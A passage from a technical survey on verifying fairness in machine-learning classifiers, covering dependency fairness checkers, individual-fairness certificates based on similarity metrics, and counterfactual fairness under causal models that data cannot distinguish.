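The second step doesn't change any decision in the box, and it removed between 11% and 96% of the neurons on average, depending on the network. The fourth step can change decisions, so any proof that depends on it applies only to the reduced network. Biswas and Rajan suggest deploying the reduced network instead of the original, which preserves the guarantee but requires the owner to use different networks for different boxes.

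Fairify settled 19 of the 25 networks within 30 minutes each, and all 19 violated dependency fairness. With an hour and smaller boxes, it settled three more and found violations in those too. One violating pair is enough to show that a network is unfair in this sense, so Fairify could settle these networks after examining a small part of the input space. On the Adult networks, it got through less than 5% of the boxes.

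FairQuant can calculate how much of the space is free of violations. Kim and colleagues compared the two tools on the same 25 networks and on seven larger ones that they trained on COMPAS data, with a limit of 30 minutes per network. The percentages are shares of the input space that each tool proved free of violations:

| Dataset and attribute | Networks | Hidden neurons | Fairify | FairQuant | FairQuant's longest run |
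| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank, age | 8 | 18 to 300 | 1% to 77% | 84% to 96% | 71 seconds |
| German, age | 5 | 9 to 124 | 0% to 99% | 33% to 99.8% | 32 seconds |
| Adult, sex | 12 | 10 to 200 | 0% to 0.6% | 19% to 91% | 8 minutes |
| COMPAS, race | 7 | 24 to 10,000 | 0% to 80% | 97% to 98% | 101 seconds |

FairQuant was much faster and found violations in all 32 networks. In the COMPAS row, one network has 10,000 neurons and FairQuant left nothing undecided, but the input space appears to contain only 625 pairs, because the share of violations for all seven networks equals the number of counterexamples divided by 625. If so, running each network 1,250 times would give the exact answer, probably in less than a second. The Adult row better shows how FairQuant performs on a large input space, and there it certified less than a third of the space for four of the twelve networks.

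Kim and colleagues also ran α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 verification competition, on the two-copy network, and it found counterexamples in seconds. They consider this result of limited use because the verifier stops at the first counterexample and doesn't show how common violations are. But one counterexample is enough to show that flipping the attribute can change a decision, and the result suggests that a good robustness tool can refute dependency fairness on networks of this size without special methods. None of these experiments measured how long a tool would need to prove that an accurate network satisfies the definition everywhere, because none of the networks did.

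### Shares of the input space and shares of people

FairQuant's percentages give equal weight to every combination of features, including many that describe people who are unlikely to exist. For example, one of Fairify's counterexamples on the Adult data is a pair of 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week. A network could therefore have a low certified share even if it treats every real applicant consistently, or a high share even if it treats real applicants inconsistently.

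Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, measured violations in both ways. They counted how often changing the protected attribute could change the decision for people in each dataset, and then for 100,000 random inputs:

| Dataset and attribute | Violations among people in the dataset | Violations among random inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS, age | 44.9% | 10.9% |
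| Adult, age | 21.6% | 3.7% |
| Adult, sex | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| German, age | 2.9% | 8.8% |
| Bank, age | 1.1% | 6.7% |

The two measures differ by a factor of three to six, and either can be the larger. For the Adult network and age, measuring over the input space would understate the problem for real people almost sixfold. Kim and colleagues point out that FairQuant could weight its regions by a population model. The certified share would then depend on the choice of model, as the offer rates in demographic parity do. Only a claim of no violations at all is independent of the population.

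NNV3, a verifier by Tumlin and colleagues, avoids the problem by checking real people one at a time. In results from September 2026, its fairness module certified 89% of Adult samples for a network with two small hidden layers and 87% for one with a single layer of 50 neurons, taking under a second per person. Each certificate covers only one person, so the results give no assurance about anyone outside the sample. If the protected attribute has only two values, a certificate also adds little to an ordinary test, because running the network once with each value shows whether that person's decision changes.

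### Tree ensembles

Banks and insurers often use tree ensembles instead of neural networks for data about people. A tree ensemble adds up the outputs of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of tests, such as whether income is above 300. The tests divide the input space into boxes, and everyone in a box gets the same score.

*Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) uses these boxes to measure violations. Its example is a loan model with three trees, which have three, four and two possible paths. Each combination of paths defines a box, so there are up to 24. One of them contains applicants with incomes from 300 to 600, two of the five race categories, and ages below 50. To find violations, the method compares a box where the model approves the loan with one where it refuses. If the two boxes overlap in every feature except race,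 each point in the overlap describes two people who differ only in race and get different decisions. The overlap is also a box, so its size is the product of its widths along those features.

A large ensemble has far too many pairs of boxes to test one by one, so BoxQTE uses an SMT solver to find the pairs that contain violations. It keeps a lower and an upper bound on the share of violations, and a user can stop it at any time. FairQuant also gives both bounds in principle, but its lower bound is often useless. That bound increases only when FairQuant finds a whole region where every pair is a violation. This never happened for the 25 Bank, German and Adult networks, even though FairQuant found up to 71,012 counterexamples in a single network. Tree ensembles are easier to handle because their boundaries are parallel to the axes, which avoids the slanted boundaries that made FairSquare slow.

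### Training and repairing networks to satisfy the definition

A verifier reports violations but doesn't remove them. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, propose a training method that starts with a fair network and tries to keep it fair. A fair starting point always exists, because a network with all its weights at zero gives everyone the same output, which satisfies dependency fairness. Such a network can hardly learn, so Zhang and Sun used tiny random weights and checked the networks with Fairify, which proved all six fair in 2 to 38 minutes. For the Adult data, the starting network was 75.4% accurate, close to the accuracy of predicting a low income for everyone.

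During training, the algorithm sometimes replaces a person's protected attribute with a random value. Survey researchers invented this technique, called randomised response, to protect people who answer sensitive questions. Zhang and Sun choose the probability of replacement so that the effects of the attribute's different values on the network's weights cancel out on average. They conclude that each update preserves fairness and that the trained network must therefore be fair.

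This guarantee is weaker than a certificate because the central theorem shows only that the updated network is fair in expectation, and the argument approximates each update with a linear function. Dependency fairness concerns every pair of people, and an effect that averages to zero can still change a decision close to the boundary. A verifier could have checked the trained networks, but Zhang and Sun ran Fairify only on the starting ones. They instead tested the trained networks on held-out people and found no violations in any of the nine combinations of dataset and attribute. Average accuracy was less than one percentage point lower than with ordinary training. The ordinary networks were sometimes very unfair. On a dataset of law students, changing a student's sex changed the prediction for 74% of the students.

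Ma and colleagues' method, ProF, repairs a trained network using 100 people from the training data. It first retrains most of the network to narrow the bounds on its internal values across all versions of each person. Then it uses an optimisation solver to find the smallest change to the last layer that keeps each person's score on the same side of zero for all those versions. The resulting proof covers only those 100 people and the people who count as similar to them. For everyone else, the improvement is measured rather than proved. Among people in the datasets, the average rate of violations across nine tests fell from 10.6% to 0.4%, and accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points.

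### Deleting the attribute

A much simpler way to guarantee dependency fairness is to remove the protected attribute from the inputs and train the network without it. If retraining is too expensive, the owner can enter the same value for everyone. A network that receives "female" for every applicant will make the same decision for a man and a woman whose other inputs are identical. Neither method needs a verifier, and both work for networks of any size and cover every possible input.

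In principle, a more complicated method can't produce a better classifier than leaving the attribute out. If a classifier satisfies dependency fairness everywhere, fixing the attribute at one value reproduces all its decisions. The classifiers that satisfy the definition are therefore exactly those that could do without the attribute. Zhang and Sun compared their method with four others, and Ma and colleagues compared theirs with three, but neither comparison included a network trained without the attribute. Without that baseline, it's hard to tell whether the more complicated methods improve on removing the attribute.

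The main objection to this definition is that it is too easy to satisfy. Suppose a lender refuses everyone in one postcode and approves everyone else, and 80% of one ethnic group lives in that postcode but only 20% of another. The approval rates are then 20% and 80%, yet the lender satisfies dependency fairness because it never uses ethnicity. The short hiring rule from earlier also satisfies it, despite giving women fewer offers. Similarly, COMPAS has unequal error rates even though its questionnaire doesn't include a question about race.

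An institution may try to correct for a proxy by setting a separate cutoff for each group, which can equalise error rates or rates of favourable decisions. But two people who differ only in the protected attribute can then get different decisions, which dependency fairness prohibits.

A violation still matters despite these problems. A counterexample identifies two people whom the classifier treats differently only because of their sex or race, which is easier to understand than a gap between two rates. Biswas and Rajan quote a developer who thought a hundred concrete examples of a problem would make it much easier to persuade colleagues to fix it. A proof that there are no counterexamples is less informative, since it doesn't rule out any effects of proxies.

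### Letting other features vary

Biswas and Rajan also verify a stricter version of the definition, ε-fairness, which treats two people as similar if they differ in the protected attribute and their other features differ by no more than set amounts. For example, a man and a woman whose ages differ by up to five years might have to receive the same decision. Deleting sex from the inputs does not guarantee this, because the network could still separate the two people by age.

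But if this requirement holds over the whole input space, the decision can't depend on age at all. Suppose the network approves a 30-year-old woman. It must then approve a 35-year-old man whose other features are the same, and therefore a 40-year-old woman, a 45-year-old man and so on. The same steps work downwards, so a five-year tolerance has the same effect as adding age to the list of protected attributes. Zhao and colleagues make the general point that such definitions rule out any decision boundary that depends on a continuous feature.

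This makes the experimental results hard to interpret. Biswas and Rajan ran two sets of relaxed queries on their 25 networks and settled 21 networks in one set and 22 in the other, each within an hour. Every settled network violated the specification, but any network that makes real use of the relaxed feature would violate it, whether or not that feature is a proxy for the protected attribute.

Small differences in a feature such as postcode mean nothing, so a query can let the feature take any value, as Biswas and Rajan did with marital status in one of their queries about race. A query that let postcode vary in this way would catch the lender in the example above, so the reply does meet the objection for a proxy that someone has identified and listed. But the lender could then delete postcode as well, and the network might reconstruct much of the same information from the applicant's school,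 employer and shopping habits. Adding each of these to the list would eventually leave the network with nothing to base a decision on. In the hiring rule, women are at a disadvantage only because they have less experience on average, and if a query let experience vary, the employer could not consider it and still pass.

One way to keep the tolerance without this collapse is to apply it only around particular people, as Ma and colleagues do. In their relaxed tests on the Adult data, two people count as similar if their weekly working hours differ by at most one. Working hours could well be a proxy for sex, but a one-hour tolerance is far too small to cover the difference between full-time and part-time work. Larger tolerances cause a different problem. When Tumlin and colleagues let all the other features vary by up to 0.1 on the network's input scale, the share of certified people fell from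 89% to 22% for one network and from 87% to 27% for the other. A person close to the decision boundary fails such a test even if the network ignores the protected attribute, so the lower figures don't show how much of the loss is related to sex or race.

The other way is to use a confidence threshold. Zhao and colleagues' definition applies only when the model is sufficiently confident about at least one of the two people. Decisions can then change gradually with age, because the model is less confident near the decision boundary and the chain of comparisons stops there. If postcode is free to vary, this definition would still detect a model that confidently rejects people because of where they live, but it would miss one in which postcode changes the decision only in close cases. Those cases could include many of the people whom the proxy affects.

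## Treating similar people alike: certificates that depend on a similarity metric

If a network must give the same yes or no to any man and woman of similar age, it can't use age at all. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) avoids this by comparing probabilities instead of decisions. Under its definition, called individual fairness, the chance of a yes may change gradually from one person to the next, but two people's chances can't differ by more than the distance between them. A verifier can check this for a given network, but only after someone has decided how far apart any two people are.

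### The definition and the version that verifiers use

Let d(x, y) be the distance between two people for the task at hand, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a loan, it might measure how much they differ in creditworthiness. A classifier M gives each person a probability distribution over outcomes, and it is individually fair if

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair x and y,

where D is the statistical distance between the two distributions. With only two outcomes, D is the difference between the two people's chances of a yes. If one applicant has a 70% chance and another is 0.1 away, the other's chance must lie between 60% and 80%. This is a Lipschitz condition, like the Lipschitz constants in robustness verification but with d in place of a norm.

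A classifier that gives everyone the same chance always satisfies the condition, even if it is useless. Dwork and colleagues therefore look for the most useful classifier that satisfies the condition. For a finite set of people, finding it is a linear program. The solution may have to make some decisions at random, because a deterministic classifier can give two people different decisions only if the distance between them is at least 1.

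Verifiers usually work with two thresholds:

|f(x′) − f(x″)| ≤ δ for every x′ and x″ with d(x′, x″) ≤ ε,

where f is the probability that the network predicts. Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, certified this property for networks that predict income from the Adult census data and credit risk from the Credit and German datasets. Their certificate is a value of δ for a chosen ε. With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, for example, no two people within 0.2 of each other get predictions more than 5 percentage points apart. That is a global claim about all pairs. A local claim fixes one person and covers only the people similar to them.

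### The local question is ordinary robustness in other coordinates

Many of these verifiers use a Mahalanobis distance, which can give features different weights and take account of correlations between them:

d(x′, x″) = √((x′ − x″)ᵀ S (x′ − x″)).

The matrix S must have no negative eigenvalues, so we can write it as BᵀB. If we describe each person by z = Bx instead of x, the distance between two people becomes the ordinary L2 distance between their z values. When B has an inverse, the network in the new coordinates is f(B⁻¹z), which is the original network with one extra linear layer in front. Checking whether everyone within ε of an applicant gets the same decision is then an L2 robustness query, so once the metric is fixed, this local check is no harder than verifying robustness and can use the same tools.

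Suppose a lender approves an applicant if the score x₁ + x₂ − 1.2 is positive. An applicant with features (1.0, 0.5) scores 0.30. With equal weights and ε = 0.2, the largest possible drop in the score is 0.2 × √(1² + 1²) = 0.28. This is less than 0.30, so the decision is certified.

If differences in x₂ count half as much, the new coordinates are z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = x₂/2, and the score becomes z₁ + 2z₂ − 1.2. The largest drop is now 0.2 × √(1² + 2²) = 0.45, so certification fails even though the lender's rule and the applicant haven't changed. A person with features (0.91, 0.15) now counts as similar to the applicant but scores −0.14 and is rejected. Certification fails once differences in x₂ count about 11% less than differences in x₁.

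If the metric ignores some direction, B has no inverse. The set of similar people then extends in that direction as far as the features' ranges allow, so the verification query must include those ranges.

Wicker, Piratla and Weller (2023), in *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*, use a faster but looser method. They enclose the set of similar people in a box and pass it through the network with interval bounds, which takes about as much computation as running the network twice. In the lending example with equal weights, the box lets both features fall by 0.2, so the score could drop by 0.4, and the method fails to certify a decision that the exact calculation certifies.

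### Benussi and colleagues: every pair at once

The global claim leaves both people in the pair unknown. As with dependency fairness, the verifier needs two copies of the network, and Vidal and Ferry treat the result as an instance of the general network verification problem. It takes more work than a robustness query because the inputs aren't confined to a small neighbourhood in which most neurons keep the same state, and because the verifier can't ignore the final sigmoid function, which turns a score into a probability. A robustness query needs only the sign of the score, but this claim depends on the probabilities themselves. Raising a score from 0 to 1 changes the probability by 23 percentage points, while raising it from 4 to 5 changes it by only 1.

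Benussi and colleagues write the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables can only be 0 or 1:

1. Write the weighted sums in both copies as linear equations.
2. Divide the input range of each curved function, such as the sigmoid, into intervals on which it bends only one way. Where it bends upwards, a chord lies above it and a tangent lies below it. Where it bends downwards, the two swap roles. The 0-or-1 variables select the interval.
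3. Rotate the features to line up with the axes of the metric, and replace the set of similar pairs with a box that contains it.
4. Maximise the difference between the two predictions.

The solver keeps a lower and an upper bound on this maximum. Both replacements can only make the maximum larger, so the upper bound is a valid δ whenever the user stops the solver. Benussi and colleagues stopped it after 180 seconds.

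They trained networks with one to four layers of 8 to 64 neurons and left out the protected attribute. At ε = 0.25, the certified δ exceeded 0.5 for every network. If those bounds are close to the true maximum, some similar people get opposite decisions, even though deleting the attribute guarantees dependency fairness.

*Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (2022) also trains networks to satisfy the property. For each person in the training data, a solver finds the similar person whose prediction differs most, and training then reduces that difference. The extended version reports a certified δ of 0.00072 for an Adult network with one layer of 100 neurons, compared with 0.042 for SenSR, an earlier method that searches for unfair pairs without proving that it has found the worst one. Training that network took nine hours. Training a Credit network with two layers of 16 neurons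 took almost 12 hours, compared with 9 seconds for SenSR.

With a δ this small and ε = 0.2, changing the prediction by 10 percentage points takes at least 139 steps of 0.2, a total distance of about 28. Most continuous features span only a few units after normalisation, so the network can hardly respond to age or working hours. It can still respond to occupation, because changing occupation is one large jump that the certificate probably doesn't cover.

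Predictions bunched around one half would also produce a small δ. Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, showed this on COMPAS data by moving every predicted probability nine tenths of the way towards one half. The share of similar pairs with too large a gap fell from 22% to zero, but no decision changed. The predictions became almost worthless as probabilities, with an average squared error of 0.244, compared with 0.25 for predicting 50% for everyone. Dividing a model's weights by 1,000 exploits the same weakness in FairZK's bound.

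### CertiFair and LCIFR: certifying decisions

Rescaling probabilities can't change the result of a verifier that compares decisions. *CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) defines two people as similar if each feature differs by no more than a set amount, and requires them to get the same decision. Its tool combines two copies of the network and passes them to a sound and complete verifier. The tool divides the input space into partitions, one for each combination of categories, and reports the share of partitions without a violation. The networks had two hidden layers of 20 or 30 neurons.

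The collapse also happens here if the test allows small differences in age, so a network can't use age within a partition that has no violations. CertiFair certified all partitions for one Adult network in a test that let the numerical features vary slightly. That network therefore gives the same decision to everyone whose categorical features match, at least if the verifier treats the numerical features as continuous. It was still 82.3% accurate, so it presumably relies on categorical features such as occupation.

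Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations*, avoid the problem by checking only around real people. Their system, LCIFR, expresses similarity as a logical rule. One rule counts two people as similar if all their categories except race match and their numerical features differ by at most α. LCIFR divides the work among a regulator, who writes the rule, a data producer, who converts people's records into another form, and a data consumer, who makes predictions from the converted records:

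1. The producer trains an encoder, a network that turns a person's features into 20 numbers and places similar people close together.
2. For a given person, a solver finds the smallest L∞ ball around their encoding that contains the encodings of everyone similar to them.
3. The consumer proves that the classifier gives the same decision throughout that ball.

The last step is an ordinary robustness proof, and the consumer doesn't need to know the rule or the person's original features. In the main experiments, the encoder had at most one hidden layer of 20 neurons and the classifier was a logistic regression, so the formula for linear classifiers would give the robustness radius directly. The full check took an average of 0.02 to 1.23 seconds per person, depending on the dataset.

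This table compares ordinary training with fairness training under rules that let the numerical features vary slightly. The LCIFR figures are shares of people in the test set, and the CertiFair figures are shares of partitions.

| Dataset | LCIFR: accuracy | LCIFR: certified people | CertiFair: accuracy | CertiFair: certified partitions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | 83.3% → 81.3% | 47.5% → 97.6% | 84.6% → 82.3% | 6.4% → 100% |
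| COMPAS | 65.6% → 63.7% | 30.9% → 75.6% | 68.3% → 65.1% | 47.2% → 100% |
| German | 76.0% → 70.0% | 68.0% → 95.5% | 75.3% → 73.0% | 8.6% → 95.1% |
| Law School | 84.4% → 84.5% | 11.6% → 28.9% | 87.6% → 79.9% | 6.9% → 51.9% |

Khedr and Shoukry also compared local and global certification on Adult. They certified 81% to 100% of cases locally, around the training data, but only 6% to 66% of partitions globally. They conclude that local checks can give a false picture of a network's fairness. The gap could also arise because any decision boundary across a numerical feature makes a partition fail.

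### Wicker and colleagues: fairness across nearby populations

A global certificate also has to cover people who will never apply, such as Wicker and colleagues' example of a three-year-old billionaire who wants a small business loan. A local certificate covers only one applicant and the people similar to them, so it may not cover next year's applicants. Distributional individual fairness lies between the two.

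For each person x, let I(x) be the largest difference between the prediction for x and the prediction for anyone similar to x. The definition requires the average of I(x) to stay below a limit for every population within a distance γ of the observed one. This distance is the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which people's features must move to turn one population into the other.

To bound this average, Wicker and colleagues enlarge the set of similar people around each person in a sample. They distribute a fixed total of extra radius among these people so that the average bound is as large as possible. The result is a valid certificate only if they find the true maximum. They argue that they can because each person's bound increases with the radius, but a solver that works by small improvements could still stop early and report a value that is too low. Suppose there are two people,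 each person's bound rises only once they get an extra radius of 1, and the total available is 1. Giving it all to one person raises the average, but an even split does not, and neither does any small change to that split, so the solver could stop there. In tests, their solver's results differed from a numerically computed optimum by up to 0.11, so these certificates are less secure than the local ones.

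The networks had two layers of 256 neurons and were trained on American census data. For predicting income, ordinary training without the protected attribute gave 82.0% accuracy, but the bound was 1.000, the maximum, so it guaranteed nothing. Training with a penalty on the local bound gave 77.1% accuracy and a distributional bound of 0.130. The strictest method reduced the bound to 0.042, but accuracy fell to 72.5%. Because the bound is an average, even 0.042 allows about 4% of people to have a similar counterpart who gets a completely different prediction.

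### Learning the metric from data

All these certificates assume that a suitable metric is available. Justifying this assumption is, according to Dwork and colleagues, one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They note that some institutions already use something like a metric, such as credit scores for loans or combinations of grades and test scores for college admissions. They suggest that machine learning could help construct distances within a group, but that comparing people from different groups may need human judgment.

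Benussi and colleagues learn their Mahalanobis metric from the dataset. They train a linear model to predict the protected attribute from the other features, and the metric ignores differences in the directions that this model uses. If weekly working hours help to predict sex, for example, differences in working hours count for less. The metric therefore discounts proxies that remain after the attribute is deleted, as long as a linear model can detect them.

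The method doesn't distinguish an unfair proxy from a relevant qualification. In the earlier hiring example, men and women have the same distribution of college ranks, but men have more experience on average. The linear model would therefore predict sex from experience alone. The resulting metric would put applicants with 5 and 15 years of experience at distance zero if their colleges had the same rank, so an employer who wanted a certificate couldn't consider experience. Some people would welcome that, for instance if women have less experience because employers refused to hire them in the past. Others would call it absurd, and nobody can settle the disagreement using the dataset.

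Benussi and colleagues also tried a simpler metric that gives the protected attribute a weight of zero and all other features equal weight. This avoids learning from biased data, but equal weights are also a convention. In the lending example, changing one weight by 11% was enough to reverse the result.

### Asking people who is similar

Another approach is to use human judgments. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) assumes a fair-minded arbiter who can recognise that two people are similar but cannot describe the metric. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) argues that even experts can hardly judge how similar two people are, and proposes asking only which people are equally deserving.

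Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, asked 20 Americans who said they had served on a jury to assess 200 defendants from Broward County. The respondents differed greatly over bail. On average, they would have granted it to 19% of the defendants they considered extremely likely to reoffend, but one respondent would have granted it to 77% of such defendants and others to none.

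Wang and colleagues then learned metrics from the ratings, treating defendants with similar risk ratings as similar people. If jurors overestimate the risk that Black defendants pose, such a metric will reproduce the error. In a separate test on COMPAS scores, the learned metric got the order wrong in 38% to 39% of comparisons, compared with 40% for ordinary distance. This improvement is smaller than the variation between runs, though Wang and colleagues call it large.

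People may not accept that similar people should get similar decisions. Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, showed 234 Americans pairs of real defendants with nearly identical criminal histories, one labelled low risk and the other high risk. In one pair, both defendants had 15 previous arrests, but one had a single previous conviction and the other had two. Participants who saw only the criminal histories called the different labels fair in 54% of their ratings. The figure was also 54% when participants were shown the defendants' sex as well, 56% with race and 58% with age, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Perhaps participants accepted that any cutoff has to separate some people who are almost the same, or perhaps they gave a second conviction more weight than it had in the researchers'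 similarity function.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a similarity function should include age and sex but ignore race. The ratings don't support that distinction, which is based partly on legal arguments and partly on participants' written reasons. Only 13 of those reasons mentioned race, and only 21 mentioned sex.

In the newest study, by Shah (November 2026), ten annotators judged 500 pairs of Black defendants from the COMPAS data and ten judged 500 pairs of white defendants, with race omitted from the descriptions. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.55 and 0.51 respectively. At these values, two annotators would agree on about three pairs in four if half the pairs counted as similar.

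Shah then asked 30 Black and 30 white respondents how large a gap in risk scores, δ, they would accept between similar defendants. The median was 3.9 percentage points for Black respondents and 6.3 for white respondents, but the samples are too small to establish a real difference. Respondents disagreed even more about δ than about the similarity metric, with kappas of 0.40 and 0.43.

One response is to satisfy everyone's standard at once, but this can require large changes to the scores. In Shah's example, four people have scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. One standard requires the first two scores to be within 1/6 of each other, and the last two as well. Another standard requires the same only of the middle two. Meeting either standard alone requires moving scores by at most 1/12. Meeting both requires moving some scores by 1/4, because the three limits together force the first and last scores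 to be within 1/2 of each other. With n people, meeting all the candidate standards can require up to n − 1 times as much movement as meeting the most demanding one.

Shah's annotators compared defendants only within the same racial group. Shah notes that a model could satisfy all such comparisons while giving everyone in one group a score of 0 and everyone in another a score of 1. To rule this out, someone has to judge which Black defendants are similar to which white defendants, and Dwork and colleagues expected that judgment to need human insight.

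### Whether the metric assumes the answer

Even a metric that everyone agreed on would already contain an answer to the moral question. People who argue about whether a hiring rule is fair to women are often arguing about how much a difference in experience should count. The metric sets that weight, and the verifier uses it without checking whether it is right.

The choice of metric can have a large effect on groups. Dwork and colleagues prove that their condition guarantees approximate demographic parity only if the two groups are close together under the metric. In the hiring example, men have five more years of experience on average, and the two distributions otherwise have the same shape. If each year of experience counts as a distance of 0.02, the groups are 0.1 apart, and an individually fair rule can produce a gap of at most 10 percentage points between their offer rates. If each year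 counts as 0.1, the gap can reach almost 50 points, and the rule would still be certified as fair. Ruoss and colleagues point out that treating everyone equally badly also satisfies the condition, and that even a careful regulator may unconsciously write bias into the similarity rule.

Dwork and colleagues say the metric will probably be only society's best current approximation to the right one, and they want it to be public and open to revision. A regulator might impose it, or a civil rights organisation might propose it. Institutions already compare people without publishing how they do it, so a stated metric at least gives critics something definite to challenge. This is a good reply to the charge that the definition hides a moral judgment, but it leaves open whether the judgment is correct and who should settle disputes about it.

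Some similarity metrics are easier for people to understand and dispute than others. A Mahalanobis matrix for the 40 features that Benussi and colleagues use for Adult has 820 separate entries, and hardly anyone could tell from reading them which applicants count as alike. LCIFR's rules are short enough to argue about. One of them, for law students, defines similarity through quantiles of certain attributes to counter the subordination of some social groups. Such a rule could treat the top tenth of each group as alike even if their test scores differ. Someone who thinks only the scores should matter could point to the exact clause they object to.

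## Law school admissions: counterfactual fairness and its untestable causal model

Choosing a similarity metric requires deciding how much a difference in experience or test scores should count, and people disagree about that. Counterfactual fairness instead uses a causal model to compare each person with the version of themselves who would have existed if their race or sex had been different. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) introduced the definition and applied it to predictions of law students' grades. Checking a predictor can be easy once someone supplies the causal model. But two causal models can fit every possible dataset equally well and still imply opposite conclusions about whether the same predictor is fair.

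### Following the attribute through to other features

A structural causal model consists of observable variables, such as race and test scores; unobserved background variables U, which the observable variables don't cause; and an equation for each observable variable that computes it from its direct causes. To intervene on a variable, we replace its equation with a constant.

For example, suppose that an admission test score follows the equation

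score = 160 − 5A + U,

where A is 1 for members of a group that attends worse schools and 0 for everyone else, and U covers everything else that affects the score. A student with A = 1 scores 157. Three steps give the score this student would have had with A = 0:

1. Abduction: infer the background factors from the observed facts. Here 157 = 160 − 5 + U, so U = 2.
2. Action: replace the equation for A with A = 0.
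3. Prediction: recompute everything that depends on A, keeping the same U. The score becomes 162.

A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x and attribute a, every other value a′ and every output y,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y ∣ X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y ∣ X = x, A = a).

The subscript A←a′ stands for steps 2 and 3. Both sides of the formula condition on the same actual person. The formula uses probabilities because the observed features may not determine U exactly, in which case abduction gives a distribution over U instead of a single value.

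A predictor that outputs the raw score is unfair to this student, since it gives 157 in one case and 162 in the other. A predictor that outputs score + 5A gives 162 in both and is fair. Under dependency fairness, however, the raw score is fair because it ignores A, and the adjusted score is unfair because it treats two people with the same score differently. A tool that calls flipping only A "counterfactual" would therefore certify the raw-score predictor, even though it is counterfactually unfair.

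Deleting the protected attribute can even create unfairness. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars but are no more likely than others to have accidents. An insurer who predicts accidents from car colour alone will overcharge members of that race. With a linear model, adding race to the inputs removes the overcharge.

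### Predicting first-year grades

The law school data come from a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American schools. The task is to predict a student's first-year average from their earlier grades (GPA) and their score on the LSAT entrance exam. Kusner and colleagues believed that race and sex influence all three, so they couldn't use any recorded features directly and built two causal models instead.

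In the first model, a hidden variable called knowledge influences GPA, LSAT and first-year grades, and has the same distribution for every race and sex. The predictor uses only an estimate of each student's knowledge. In the second model, GPA and LSAT each equal a contribution from race and sex plus an error term. The predictor subtracts that contribution from each score and uses the error terms that remain.

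| Predictor | Information used | Root mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair under the second model | error terms | 0.918 |
| Fair under the first model | estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

The two fair predictors have errors 5% and 6% larger than the full predictor's. Not all of this increase is a loss, because the recorded first-year grades are biased under both models, and a fair predictor should not reproduce that bias.

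To test the other two predictors, Kusner and colleagues simulated students from the first model, with their actual race and sex and then with different ones. Changing race shifted the predictions of both. Changing sex made little difference, because the fitted model contains only a weak link from sex to GPA and LSAT. All these results assume that the first model is true.

Data can rule out some causal models. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, repeated the experiment and tested whether the hidden variables were independent of race and sex. The test did not reject independence for estimated knowledge (p = 0.95), but it did for the error terms, with p = 0.013 for GPA and about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for LSAT. This is strong evidence against the second model as they fitted it. However, a model can pass every such test and still be wrong about individuals.

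### Two models that no data can separate

Let A and U be independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1. In model 1, a person's only feature is X = U. In model 2, that feature is X = U xor A, which is 1 when exactly one of U and A is 1.

| | Model 1: X = U | Model 2: X = U xor A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of people with each combination of A and X | 25% | 25% |
| Share with X = 1 when an experimenter assigns A at random | 50% for both values of A | 50% for both values of A |
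| Effect of changing one person's A | X stays the same | X flips |
| Predictor "output X" | fair to everyone | unfair to everyone |
| Predictor "output X xor A" | unfair to everyone | fair to everyone |

Neither a larger dataset nor an experiment would help, because nobody can observe the same person with both values of A. Access to the network's weights wouldn't help either, since we already know everything about the predictor "output X". A verifier could prove that it ignores A and satisfies demographic parity exactly, but whether it is counterfactually fair depends on how people come to have their features. The only predictors that are fair under both models give everyone the same chance of each output.

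*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (De Lara, 2025) gives a similar example with a continuous outcome. In an imaginary randomised trial, the average health outcome is 7.8 at dose 4 and 9.7 at dose 6, with a standard deviation of 1 at each dose. Alice took dose 4 and had an outcome of 5, far below average. In one model, patients keep their rank when the dose changes, so Alice would have had 6.9 at dose 6. In the other, the ranks reverse and she would have had 12.6. Both models predict the same results for any trial. De Lara concludes that analysts can only choose between such assumptions, and proposes a way to state the choice openly.

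These examples are typical. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) cites a theorem that observational data alone almost never determine the answers to counterfactual questions, and *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) explains that experimental data generally do not determine them either. Kusner and colleagues accepted this from the start and described structural equations as "in general unfalsifiable even if interventional data for all variables is available".

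A weaker requirement is that assigning A at random would not change the average output. An experiment could in principle test this. But "output X" meets the requirement under model 2, where changing A would help half of the people and harm the other half. Kusner and colleagues reject the weaker requirement for this reason. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) makes the general point that non-trivial claims about fairness to individuals need assumptions about how a person's outcomes in different worlds are related.

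Another option is to consider fewer models. *CAFE* (2026) proves that, within a restricted class of causal models, the data determine an individual's counterfactual outcome. No such class can contain both of De Lara's models, since they fit the same data and disagree about Alice. Choosing the class therefore settles Alice's counterfactual outcome, which the data alone cannot do. One common restriction is to assume that each variable equals a function of its causes plus an error term, which gives 6.9 for Alice.

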